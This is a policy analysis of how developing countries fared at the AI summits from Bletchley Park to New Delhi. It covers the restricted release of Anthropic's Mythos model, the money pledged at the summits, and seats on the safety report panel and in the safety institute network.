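Developing countries have little control over the source of catastrophic AI risks. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* describes most of the world as "an AI taker", dependent on decisions in the United States and China, the only two countries it considers able to develop frontier models. An AI taker gains a lot if the two powers agree to be careful, but it could not bring about the same result alone.

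The early summits were unusual because they brought the United States, China and AI companies together on catastrophic risk, whereas many other organisations already worked on development and digital divides. The United States and China endorsed the same warning about loss of control at Bletchley Park, and companies made commitments on safety testing in Seoul. Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the two-track proposal for the summits, asked Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. Her question supports holding a small meeting on frontier risk, but a broad summit on access could take place alongside it.

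The early summits were less useful to poor countries than this argument implies. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' statement commits any money to poor countries' cyber defences. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's head, said in 2026 that rich economies had to find a way to help the developing world defend itself, because attackers will use any big weakness in a connected financial system (The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*). She added that fixing software costs money and that governments should budget for it. A frontier-risk agenda based on her advice would look more like development aid than the Bletchley agenda did.

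Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission and a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, had a simpler reason for giving severe risk less attention. He told Transformer shortly before the summit that "the worst has not come true" in the previous two years, though he accepted that risks remained. Two years without the worst outcomes are weak evidence when models are improving so quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models, and within two months Anthropic judged one of its own too dangerous to release to the public.

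### Whether the aims are compatible

Some researchers reject the choice between risk and access. The best developed example is the African agenda of Segun and colleagues, whose 25 authors work mostly at African institutions. They apply the three categories of the International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) to African cases. These include fabricated audio in Kenya's 2022 election, facial recognition cameras that activists in Zimbabwe fear the state will use against them, and medical tools that fail during power cuts. They also cover armed groups that use AI for propaganda and might one day hijack military systems.

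The paper's plan has five parts:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The plan would start from a low base. Only 26.8% of the states measured in the paper showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had a dedicated safety institute. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a summary of the paper, names Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the only states with meaningful activity.

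The two aims fit together best in local-language testing. A tester needs fluent speakers, realistic questions and computing time to check whether a model gives sound medical advice in Hausa, and needs the same resources to check whether it refuses to help a criminal who writes in Hausa. Money for one kind of test therefore pays for much of the other. The Seoul ministers came close to this idea in their line on testing across languages and cultures.

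Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the paper, also helped set up a Global South Research Network on AI Safety with partners including the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and planned to launch it in New Delhi. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a research group on AI governance, told Transformer that the safety field had failed to include the Global South in its discussions and called this a flaw. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has argued for spreading control of AI more widely. He told Fortune that the world should not end up with "two hegemons who each control part" of it (Nolan).

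The African agenda makes safety and access look compatible partly by defining safety very broadly. If job losses, electronic waste and dependence on foreign firms are all safety problems, most demands for access also count as demands for safety. But a ministry with three AI specialists would still have to decide whether they test models or negotiate for chips.

Even a broad definition leaves some choices between access and safety. Cheap foreign infrastructure increases access, but Segun and colleagues count dependence on it among the risks. They mention Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Open-weight models cause a sharper conflict. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from someone who misuses it, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A start-up in Dakar can download an open-weight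 model to avoid monthly fees, but an extremist group can download the same model. The benefits probably outweigh the danger for ordinary models, but that is much harder to argue for a model that can break into most computer systems.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

The conflict became a practical one on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software and combining them into attacks. TechCentral reported that the British AI Security Institute judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

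Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. The company expected many rivals to have models of the same class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so delay was useful only if defenders used the time well. This is an example of the frontier-risk agenda in practice. The reasoning is sound but doesn't address who should choose the defenders, and no developing-country government had a part in that choice.

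#### Who got in

Early reports of who had access named mostly American companies and banks. According to a paper by aieonme that argues for a Latin American response, the first group included no Latin American organisations. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming them all. Fortune (2026) mentions Japan and South Korea among the countries with access.

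Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would do the most damage. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people with a limited programme, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Only four African states have more than 100 million inhabitants, and a bank that serves everyone in Botswana would reach about 2.5 million.

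Botswana still benefits if Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw in software that Botswana's banks use. Anthropic chose many of its new partners because organisations around the world rely on their code. But someone in Botswana has to install the update, and foreign vendors will not repair systems built locally, so this protection reaches poor countries late and only in part.

#### How developing countries reacted

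Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by number of customers, applied for early access and was negotiating with Anthropic by late April. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, still praised the restriction, telling TechCentral that attackers and defenders had usually obtained new tools at the same time and that giving defenders a head start was "a very good thing". Standard Bank, another large bank, also wanted companies to hold back models with strong cyber capabilities until they understood the risks. South Africa's central bank said only that it was monitoring developments.

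India was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model but also wanted access to it. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met senior bankers and regulators about the model, and the authorities called the risks unprecedented (Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*). Officials then asked the US government and Anthropic for "equitable" access for Indian companies (Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). They also wanted Anthropic to host its models in India so that banks and telecoms networks would not depend on foreign servers (Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*).

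Indian organisations were reportedly part of the June expansion. MyIndMakers' *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*, which relies on the Economic Times, adds that the national cybersecurity agency may have been among them. But the Indian government also had reservations about access, and at some point barred banks from using Mythos over security fears, according to Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears*.

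The South African banks and the Indian government accepted that access to Mythos should be limited and tried to get on the list; neither asked Anthropic to release the model to everyone. In these two countries, the dispute was mostly about who decides which defenders get access. Both countries have large economies, strong banks and an office whose requests Anthropic will answer, so their reaction is weak evidence of how Malawi or Nepal would respond.

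Nugraha thinks joining the programme one by one is not enough. He points out that organisations outside it lose early warning and time to prepare, as well as the use of a product. He wants Southern countries to form a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" that shares intelligence, compares weak points in banking and energy, and bargains together for access to testing. No government appears to have taken this up.

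Information about the flaws a model finds can sometimes be shared more widely than the model itself. In May Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries and central banks, on the flaws that Mythos had found, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). South Africa, India, Brazil and Indonesia are members. A briefing lets a regulator warn its banks without giving anyone a tool for attack, which serves both the risk and access agendas. Most African countries are not members, so the information would have to reach them some other way.

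#### When nationality became the test

The Trump administration then imposed a much blunter restriction on 12 June, barring everyone except US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models. Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users. The ban also covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was available worldwide the next day.

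A supporter of the frontier-risk agenda can defend Anthropic's restriction and oppose the US government's. Anthropic had selected organisations by the damage an attack on them could do, and planned to add more. The US government excluded people by nationality, including many who were trying to prevent attacks. Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

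The ban was the more worrying of the two for governments that had planned to build on American models. India hoped to use such models in fields including health care and agriculture, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said that "we can't have abrupt cut-offs" (ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026)). He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that at a meeting in Washington he had received what he understood as an assurance that the United States would not withdraw access once granted. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from India's ruling party, instead called for India to build its own AI (Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026)).

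Countries with less bargaining power cannot expect a similar assurance. The commentator Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that many governments had planned to rely on widely available, good-enough models, and that economic and security limits on frontier access upset those plans. Part of the restriction remains, as Anthropic now offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Developing countries have a practical interest in how developers judge severe risk, because those judgements can determine which models these countries are allowed to use.

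### Who moved the agenda

States from Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia made up about a third of the signatories at Bletchley Park and at the Seoul ministers' meeting, where governments endorsed long passages on severe risk. Their share was lowest in Paris, where those passages disappeared. This timing does not fit well with the view that developing countries joined the summits, asked for access and pushed safety aside.

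France made the first large shift away from safety. The Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 already called the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit", almost eight months before India was announced as co-chair. Transformer blames Macron personally for "jettisoning the safety focus". Wider access was one of his stated aims, and it gave him a respectable reason for the change. Poorer countries had real needs, and the focus on safety stood in their way, but Macron also had French reasons for dropping it, since France wanted investment and a stronger European industry.

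American politics had moved in the same direction. Alanoca and Okolo describe a Paris summit surrounded by the "deregulatory fever" and anti-safety talk of President Trump's first hundred days. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, so it is unclear how much its views shaped the wording. It did sign the New Delhi text, which does not mention risk and includes support for voluntary, industry-led measures. India may have chosen that language to win American support, but only the drafts could show whether it did.

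AI companies had an interest in a summit that promoted adoption and relied on voluntary measures. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, moving away from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions, and they report concern about corporate control of the discussion. But the companies' aims differed, and in June 2026 Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in AI development, which the Trump administration would not accept, according to Chatham House.

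India contributed more to the change than any other developing country. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and listed three goals for the summit: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a supplier of AI services to the whole world, and spreading access to compute, data and algorithms. The second goal is an export policy whose customers would include other developing countries. Singh also insisted that the safety of frontier models was still "on the table", and India gave the subject its own working group.

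Other developing countries asked for access, in Kigali and elsewhere, and Velasco is probably right that catastrophic risk is not a high priority for most of them. But countries can ask for computing power without asking others to stop discussing biological weapons. Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Chile and Mexico endorsed the Seoul passages on severe risk.

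Some officials have wanted more safety work than the summits offered. Segun and colleagues report that the African Union raised concerns about the lack of rules for lethal autonomous weapons, and that Kenya hosted an African consultation on the responsible use of military AI in 2024. Neither subject could make much progress at an AI summit. A note at the top of the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with the approach of the earlier summits. That exclusion may leave out the most urgent safety question for governments in the Sahel, where armed groups attack military bases.

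The evidence suggests that the French government began the change in agenda, that the United States and much of the industry favoured it, and that India took it further, partly for its own reasons. Demand from poorer countries made the new agenda easier to defend, but there is little sign that they asked for the old one to be dropped.

Severe risk returned to the agenda in Washington in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of its newest models, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House describes these steps as a shift towards ad hoc government control. India had to raise access again in private talks with American officials, four months after a summit devoted to it.

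## Money and training pledged at the summits

Britain focused the first summit on catastrophic risk, and also announced the first money for developing countries there. The two Seoul texts don't specify any amount of money. In Paris, France and its partners launched a body that gives grants. In New Delhi, companies announced investments hundreds of times larger, mostly in India.

A recipient keeps a grant, has to repay a loan, and usually owns nothing that a commercial investor builds. Some announcements include money that donors had already promised or spent.

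| Summit | Pledge | Sum and period | Recipients | Kind of money | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | AI for development: Britain, Canada, Gates Foundation | About £80 million over five years | Africa first, later Asia | Grants, partly for existing work | British-Canadian part runs to March 2029 |
| Paris | Current AI: France, foundations, Google, Salesforce | $400 million, no stated period | Public-interest projects worldwide | Grants | $3.2 million granted by July 2026 |
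| New Delhi | Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | India | Commercial investment | Announced |
| New Delhi | Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | India | Commercial investment | Announced |
| New Delhi | Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030 | Global South, including India | Commercial investment, partly announced before | "On pace", the company said |
| New Delhi | Google's two funds | $30 million each | Government and science projects | Probably grants | Announced |
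| New Delhi | Global Fund for AI, a UN proposal | $3 billion | Developing countries | Voluntary contributions | No known payments |

### The British-led programme

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain announced an £80 million ($100 million) collaboration on AI for development, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists Canada, the Gates Foundation, the United States and African organisations as partners. The partners' five-year plan was to fund postgraduate training, create or expand at least eight AI laboratories at African universities, and help at least ten countries write rules for AI. They also wanted AI to work for the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages.

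*UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa* (Lloyd, 2023) lists the shares as £38 million from Britain, £24.7 million from the Gates Foundation and £20.5 million from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian state body that funds research in developing countries. These add up to £83.2 million. The breakdown includes no American money, although an official from USAID, the US aid agency, endorsed the plan.

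Part of Canada's share was probably not new money. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) puts the centre's contribution to the partnership with Britain at CAD11.2 million. The donors gave their overall total as both £80 million and CAD130 million. At that exchange rate, IDRC's contribution was about £7 million, a third of Canada's £20.5 million. The other two-thirds presumably paid for separate AI research, some of it already under way. IDRC had launched the programme's first phase with Sweden's aid agency in 2020, before the summit, on a budget of CAD20 million.

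The Gates Foundation's share is also outside the British-Canadian budget. The £80 million was therefore the combined spending of several donors rather than a single fund. The donors meet regularly to align their spending, according to AI4D, the programme's website.

*AI for Development* (FCDO, 2025), an annual review by the British foreign ministry, covers the first year of the new phase. By then Britain and Canada had extended the programme to Asia. Britain's contribution had risen to £53 million, and the two countries' combined total was £63.6 million. By April 2025, with four of the five years left, Britain had paid out about £6.5 million, or 12% of its share.

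The programme had 12 laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, more than the eight Britain had promised. Canada alone paid for the ones in Mali and Burkina Faso. The 12 probably include the three laboratories set up in the first phase. Of the programme's 34 projects, 15 also came from the first phase. The only beneficiaries officials counted were 1,100 people who had used health tools from that phase.

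Some of the projects are cheap and practical. A Ghanaian team trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to identify species that may carry disease, and it was right 92% of the time. South African researchers built air-quality sensors for about $100 each, installed 30 around Johannesburg and planned another 120. Training has also been small in scale so far. A centre in Kenya mentored 13 African innovators and invited people with disabilities to apply for four doctoral and three early-career research scholarships.

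The programme's influence on policy may matter more. Researchers it funded helped draft national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. This help is valuable to governments with few specialists, but it also means that British and Canadian aid supported some of the people who wrote African AI policy. Okolo's warning about donors' priorities in the Kigali process applies here too.

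The programme's future funding is less clear. The British review mentions USAID only as a former participant, which had agreed to help pay for a computing project before the US government restructured the agency. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, September 2026) found one line for technology, worth £70 million, in Britain's aid allocations for the next three years. Vota could not confirm whether the AI programme comes under that line. If it does, it could take up about half of the money. The official record still lists the programme as running.

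### Current AI

France's main contribution in Paris was Current AI, the public-interest AI platform named in the summit statement. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) describes a $400 million investment in datasets, open-source tools, and ways to audit AI systems and measure their effects. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported founder Martin Tisné's argument that AI could either concentrate power in a few firms with proprietary models or spread it through open ones.

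The lists of founding countries differ. The Paris statement names nine, including India, which the Atlantic Council also counts as a backer. The organisation's launch announcement also names nine country partners, but includes Switzerland instead of India. India may have joined too late for the announcement, or it may have supported the idea in the statement without becoming a formal partner.

The announcement lists country partners, which are not necessarily donors, separately from seven "core partners": the French government, Google, Salesforce, AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. France gave €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile promised support, but the announcement gives no sum for any of them.

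Tisné chairs the board. He also runs AI Collaborative, one of the core partners, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive that July. Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later took the job. Partnership alone does not give Kenya or Morocco a vote on how Current AI spends its money. Without a vote, they are in much the same position as governments that endorse a summit text late.

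Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after the Paris summit. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, The Next Web reported. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline software that keeps Indigenous people's data inside their territory. The grants total 0.8% of the $400 million.

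Current AI wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but in July 2026 its commitments were still only a little over the $400 million announced at its launch. Bdeir says "Scale is not always the measure." She has a point about languages, at least, where a small grant can pay for recordings that no company would buy. A new organisation also needs time to hire staff and choose projects.

Besides making grants, it worked with the Indian government's language unit to develop Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. It published the design for others to build on. In Geneva in July 2026, it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks.

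### The investments announced in New Delhi

Reports of the New Delhi summit often cite investment figures of $200 billion or $250 billion. The lower figure is from Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology in India over two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Research ICT Africa gives a total of $250 billion, probably from a later count of similar pledges, and does not break it down by country.

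Vaishnaw's $200 billion figure covers only India, so none of it was for Kenya, Bangladesh or Peru. Most of the money Nolan lists comes from India. The conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms company Jio pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and Adani pledged $100 billion for data centres that run on renewable energy.

These two pledges seem to account for the whole $200 billion, but they cover much longer periods than two years. At an even rate of spending, the two companies would invest roughly $50 billion to $55 billion in the first two years. To reach $200 billion in that time, other investors would have to supply about $150 billion, or Reliance and Adani would have to spend much faster at the start. The other deals for which Nolan gives a price are far smaller, such as a $600 million investment led by the American firm Blackstone in Neysa, an Indian cloud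 company.

Microsoft made the only very large pledge that includes developing countries other than India. It said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. The year before, it had committed $17.5 billion to India. If that is part of the $50 billion, at most $32.5 billion remains for other countries. Nolan gives no breakdown by country. The poorest states are likely to get little, because companies put data centres where they expect customers and reliable electricity.

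Among the company announcements, Google's two funds, one for AI in government and one for science, are the closest thing to aid. Together they total $60 million, or 0.03% of the investment Vaishnaw expected in India. Nolan does not say which countries can apply. Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm support 26 projects on more than 50 African languages, through a scheme that appears to be separate from the summits.

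Development banks seem to have offered little new. *New Delhi summit calls for AI in the public interest*, published by the French development bank AFD, describes projects that the bank already supported before the summit, including better flood and landslide forecasts in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, satellite monitoring of forests in Assam, and an offline teaching tool in Senegal. AFD gives no new sum and does not say whether the recipients must repay the money.

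India gained far more from its summit than its guests did. A government that came to New Delhi seeking grants could at best apply to a company fund. Investment can still create jobs and put computing power nearby, but investors choose the country and set the price.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, a proposal closer to what poor countries wanted. The fund would pay for digital skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries in developing countries. The idea came from his advisory body on AI, and he had included it in a 2025 report to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to finance capacity building, according to the South Centre.

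The fund would help every country reach the minimum AI capacity that Guterres had proposed in that report. Each country would also have a national AI strategy and take part in international cooperation. Companies look for the best return and most donors look for the best proposal, so both tend to favour countries that already have engineers and laboratories. A fund that worked towards a minimum would instead have reason to start with the countries furthest below it.

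The passage that the South Centre quotes does not quantify the minimum. It could mean a few trained officials and some rented computing time, or a national data centre. Splitting $3 billion equally among 130 developing countries would give each about $23 million. At the price of Yotta's project in India, that would buy 160 to 240 chips and leave nothing for staff, electricity or data. Neighbouring countries would get more from the money if they shared a data centre, and some small states might do better to spend all of it on people.

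No government or company appears to have paid into the fund. The South Centre named no contributor in May 2026, three months after Guterres's speech, and contributions would be voluntary. The $60 billion fund in the Kigali declaration also has no known contributions. These are the two largest funds proposed for developing countries.

### How large the sums are

The table divides the main pledges by the number of countries and people they might serve. It assumes 48 countries and 1.2 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, 130 countries and 6.5 billion people in the developing world, and 1.4 billion people in India. The first three rows show one-off totals, while the last shows one year of Reliance's pledge, assuming the money is spent evenly over time.

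| Money | Spread over | Per country | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for development, $100 million | Sub-Saharan Africa | $2.1 million | 8 cents |
| Current AI, $400 million | All developing countries | $3.1 million | 6 cents |
| Global Fund for AI, $3 billion | All developing countries | $23 million | 46 cents |
| Reliance, $15.7 billion in one year | India | $15.7 billion | $11 |

At that rate, Reliance would spend as much as the whole Global Fund in about ten weeks, and as much as Current AI's first grants in under two hours. Like most of the donors' money, Reliance's has only been announced.

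The gap looks less extreme if the aim is to train people. The $2.1 million that an average African country would get from the British-led collaboration could pay for a good university laboratory for several years, whereas Reliance has to buy land, chips and power supplies. More money could also be hard to spend well at first. One risk FCDO lists for the programme is that a sudden inflow of funds could overwhelm the few African institutions able to manage it.

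None of this helps a country that wants its own computing power. A 1,000-chip cluster at Yotta's price could cost more than the British-led collaboration planned to spend in all of sub-Saharan Africa over five years. The summits have produced enough money to train researchers and collect data in some countries, but not enough to build infrastructure in more than one or two countries.

Governments' own AI budgets can be larger than the aid. Rwanda's budget for its AI policy, for example, is roughly 36 times the average country's share of the British-led funding.

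### Dependence on donors and companies

Critics of this aid and investment worry that it ties recipients to the donors' cloud services and models. For example, a company might give a health ministry free computing time and train the ministry's staff on the company's system. The ministry then stores its records on that system and builds its software around one model. When the free period ends, the ministry can leave only by moving the data, rewriting the software and retraining the staff, so it will probably pay whatever the company charges.

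The supplier could also cut off the service. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", according to Nolan. Mensch has a commercial reason to say this, because Mistral sells an alternative to American models. But the American ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026 did cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

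American officials see the same arrangement as an opportunity for poorer countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that countries should adopt American technology and build their own AI capabilities on it. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. That is surely right about chips, but it does not mean a country should rely on suppliers from a single foreign power.

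The objection is strongest against commercial data centres, which remain under the investor's control. Research ICT Africa plans to study whether the money pledged in New Delhi serves the public interest and local infrastructure or only "extractive frontier models". The British-led programme mostly gives grants to African universities, which keep the skills after the funding ends, although its laboratory in Ghana has also worked with Google. Google is also a core partner of Current AI, which aims partly to reduce dependence on large companies.

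Defenders of such deals reply that no other money is available, which is a serious argument in the case of Malawi or Nepal. British aid to Africa in 2026 was 56% below its 2024/25 level, according to Vota, and Bond's *FCDO annual report* (2026) reports cuts of up to 90% for some African countries. If a ministry turns down a company's data centre, the Global Fund will not provide one.

The argument for accepting money with conditions attached is less convincing for countries with more choices. Rwanda and India spend their own public money, and Huawei and the Emirati company G42 compete with American firms in Africa. A Chinese or Emirati supplier can create the same dependence as an American one, but a government with two offers can bargain over where its data is stored and how it could later switch suppliers. Having only one offer explains why a government accepts the money, but it does not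 justify every condition attached.

Recipients also depend on donors' budgets. Vota warns that when a donor neither funds nor withdraws a promise, ministries in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda write national plans that count on the support and discover the shortfall only when they try to carry out those plans. He wants Britain to say whether its 2030 targets for digital aid, which include the eight African laboratories, still stand. Publishing the answer would cost almost nothing and would let those ministries plan around the money they will receive.

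## Seats on the safety report panel and in the network of safety institutes

The first two summits led to two expert bodies that work between summits: the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report and an international network of AI safety institutes. Ten states from Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia have a nominee on the panel, but only Kenya and Singapore belong to the network.

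### Who advises and who writes

Governments nominate the report's advisers, while its chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final say on the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Every country at the Bletchley Park summit could nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which had to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. When members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach a consensus, and Bengio decided if they could not. A member who still objected to the near-final version could have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix.

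A government with a nominee on the panel sees drafts of the report early and can object in print, but it cannot block a finding. This applies equally to China and Rwanda. The rule is sensible because governments with a veto could remove findings that embarrass them. It also gives the writers more power than the advisers, because the writers produce the drafts and decide with Bengio how to respond to comments.

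The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) list their contributors. The table shows how many came from the four regions.

| Edition | Countries with a nominee | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 32 |
| February 2026 | 10 of 29 | 0 of 33 | 2 of 24 |

The table groups writers and senior advisers by the location of the institution they worked for. "Writers" covers the lead writers and the rest of the writing group, but not Bengio. Nearly all the writers worked in North America or Europe, with one or two at institutions in China and Hong Kong.

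The location of a writer's institution may not reflect their background or expertise. Chinasa Okolo, who has written widely on African AI policy, helped write the 2025 edition while at the Brookings Institution in Washington. She did not help write the 2026 edition. Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile were among the senior advisers for both editions.

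The same ten states had nominees for both editions: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore. They make up about a third of the countries on the panel, almost the same share as at Bletchley Park. The number of countries fell from 30 to 29 because the United States dropped off the list. *International AI Safety Report*, a UK government notice naming the panel's members, shows a US Commerce Department lawyer still on the list in July 2025.

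Brazil, Chile and India nominated university professors to the panel, while Kenya and Nigeria nominated ministry officials. Rwanda chose Crystal Rugege, who runs the centre that co-hosted the Kigali summit. The Philippine nominee in 2025 came from a data company. An official with other duties will probably have less time than a professor to check a technical draft of more than 200 pages, so some countries may comment less than others even though they have the same number of seats.

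Membership of the panel still depends on whom Britain invited in 2023. The British notice describes the 30 countries as those invited to Bletchley Park, which would mean that Mexico was invited even though it did not sign the declaration. The original rules called for a membership review after each summit, but no country joined between the report's two editions. Of the 36 states from the four regions that signed the New Delhi declaration, 27 have no nominee on the panel, including Morocco, Senegal and Bangladesh. The UN Scientific Panel, by contrast, drew its 40 members from an open call with more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations.

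### The section that disappeared

In its section on the global divide in AI research and development, the 2025 edition reports that developers in the United States produced 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. It attributes the divide mainly to rising costs. A top chip cost $20,000 to $30,000 in late 2024, and a leading model needed thousands of them or more.

The section also explains why the divide persists. Researchers who cannot afford to train a model adapt one released by a foreign company, but these models tend to be less accurate in the researchers' languages. They often need partners in richer countries to get computing time and to publish in leading venues. Students then move to where the laboratories are. Many who stay behind can find work labelling data for foreign companies, often with few protections, and the work sometimes exposes them to disturbing images and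 text.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledged that nobody knew how to close the gap in AI research between richer and poorer countries. It found no evidence that company training programmes lead to important new models in poorer countries. It was also unclear whether new data centres would attract talent or stand unused for lack of it. The size of the gap was uncertain too, because the usual measures count papers in leading English-language journals and conferences, and visa rules and fees exclude many researchers from these. India was a partial exception, as its concentration of skilled AI workers had grown by 263% since 2016.

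The 2026 edition has no such section. In his foreword, Bengio explains that after "extensive consultation" the team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The team also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Near the front, Bengio and colleagues still include one finding on inequality, that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

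The same ten states from the four regions had nominees when the section appeared and when it disappeared. They may have objected to the removal without success, or they may have agreed that the UN panel was a better place for the subject. No public record seems to show which happened, or to link any passage in either edition to a developing country's nominee. According to the 2026 edition, the safety report panel "provided technical feedback only".

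Hosting the summit gave India a more visible place in the report than its panel seat did. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition, as a French minister had helped write one before the Paris summit. He linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and called for fair access to compute and data. The foreword did not change the report's findings, and the report has no chapter on such access.

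The outside reviewers became more varied between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 list has very few organisations from developing countries, one of which is the South African company Lelapa AI. The 2026 reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, India's technology industry association NASSCOM, and the African companies Digital Umuganda and Qhala. These groups could comment on a draft, much as the panel did, without a nomination from their governments.

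### How Kenya entered the network

No African, Latin American or South Asian state was among the ten countries that planned the network of safety institutes in Seoul. But Kenya attended as a member when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. He also said it aimed to make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", the Kenya News Agency reported.

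Kenya is the only member of the network that had not endorsed the plan in Seoul. There seems to be no published explanation for its admission. Kenya had attended both summits, and its president had made a state visit to Washington six months before the American-led launch of the network, so diplomacy may have helped as much as technical ability.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", but the membership did not change. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South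 Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have not joined.

### What a state needs to join

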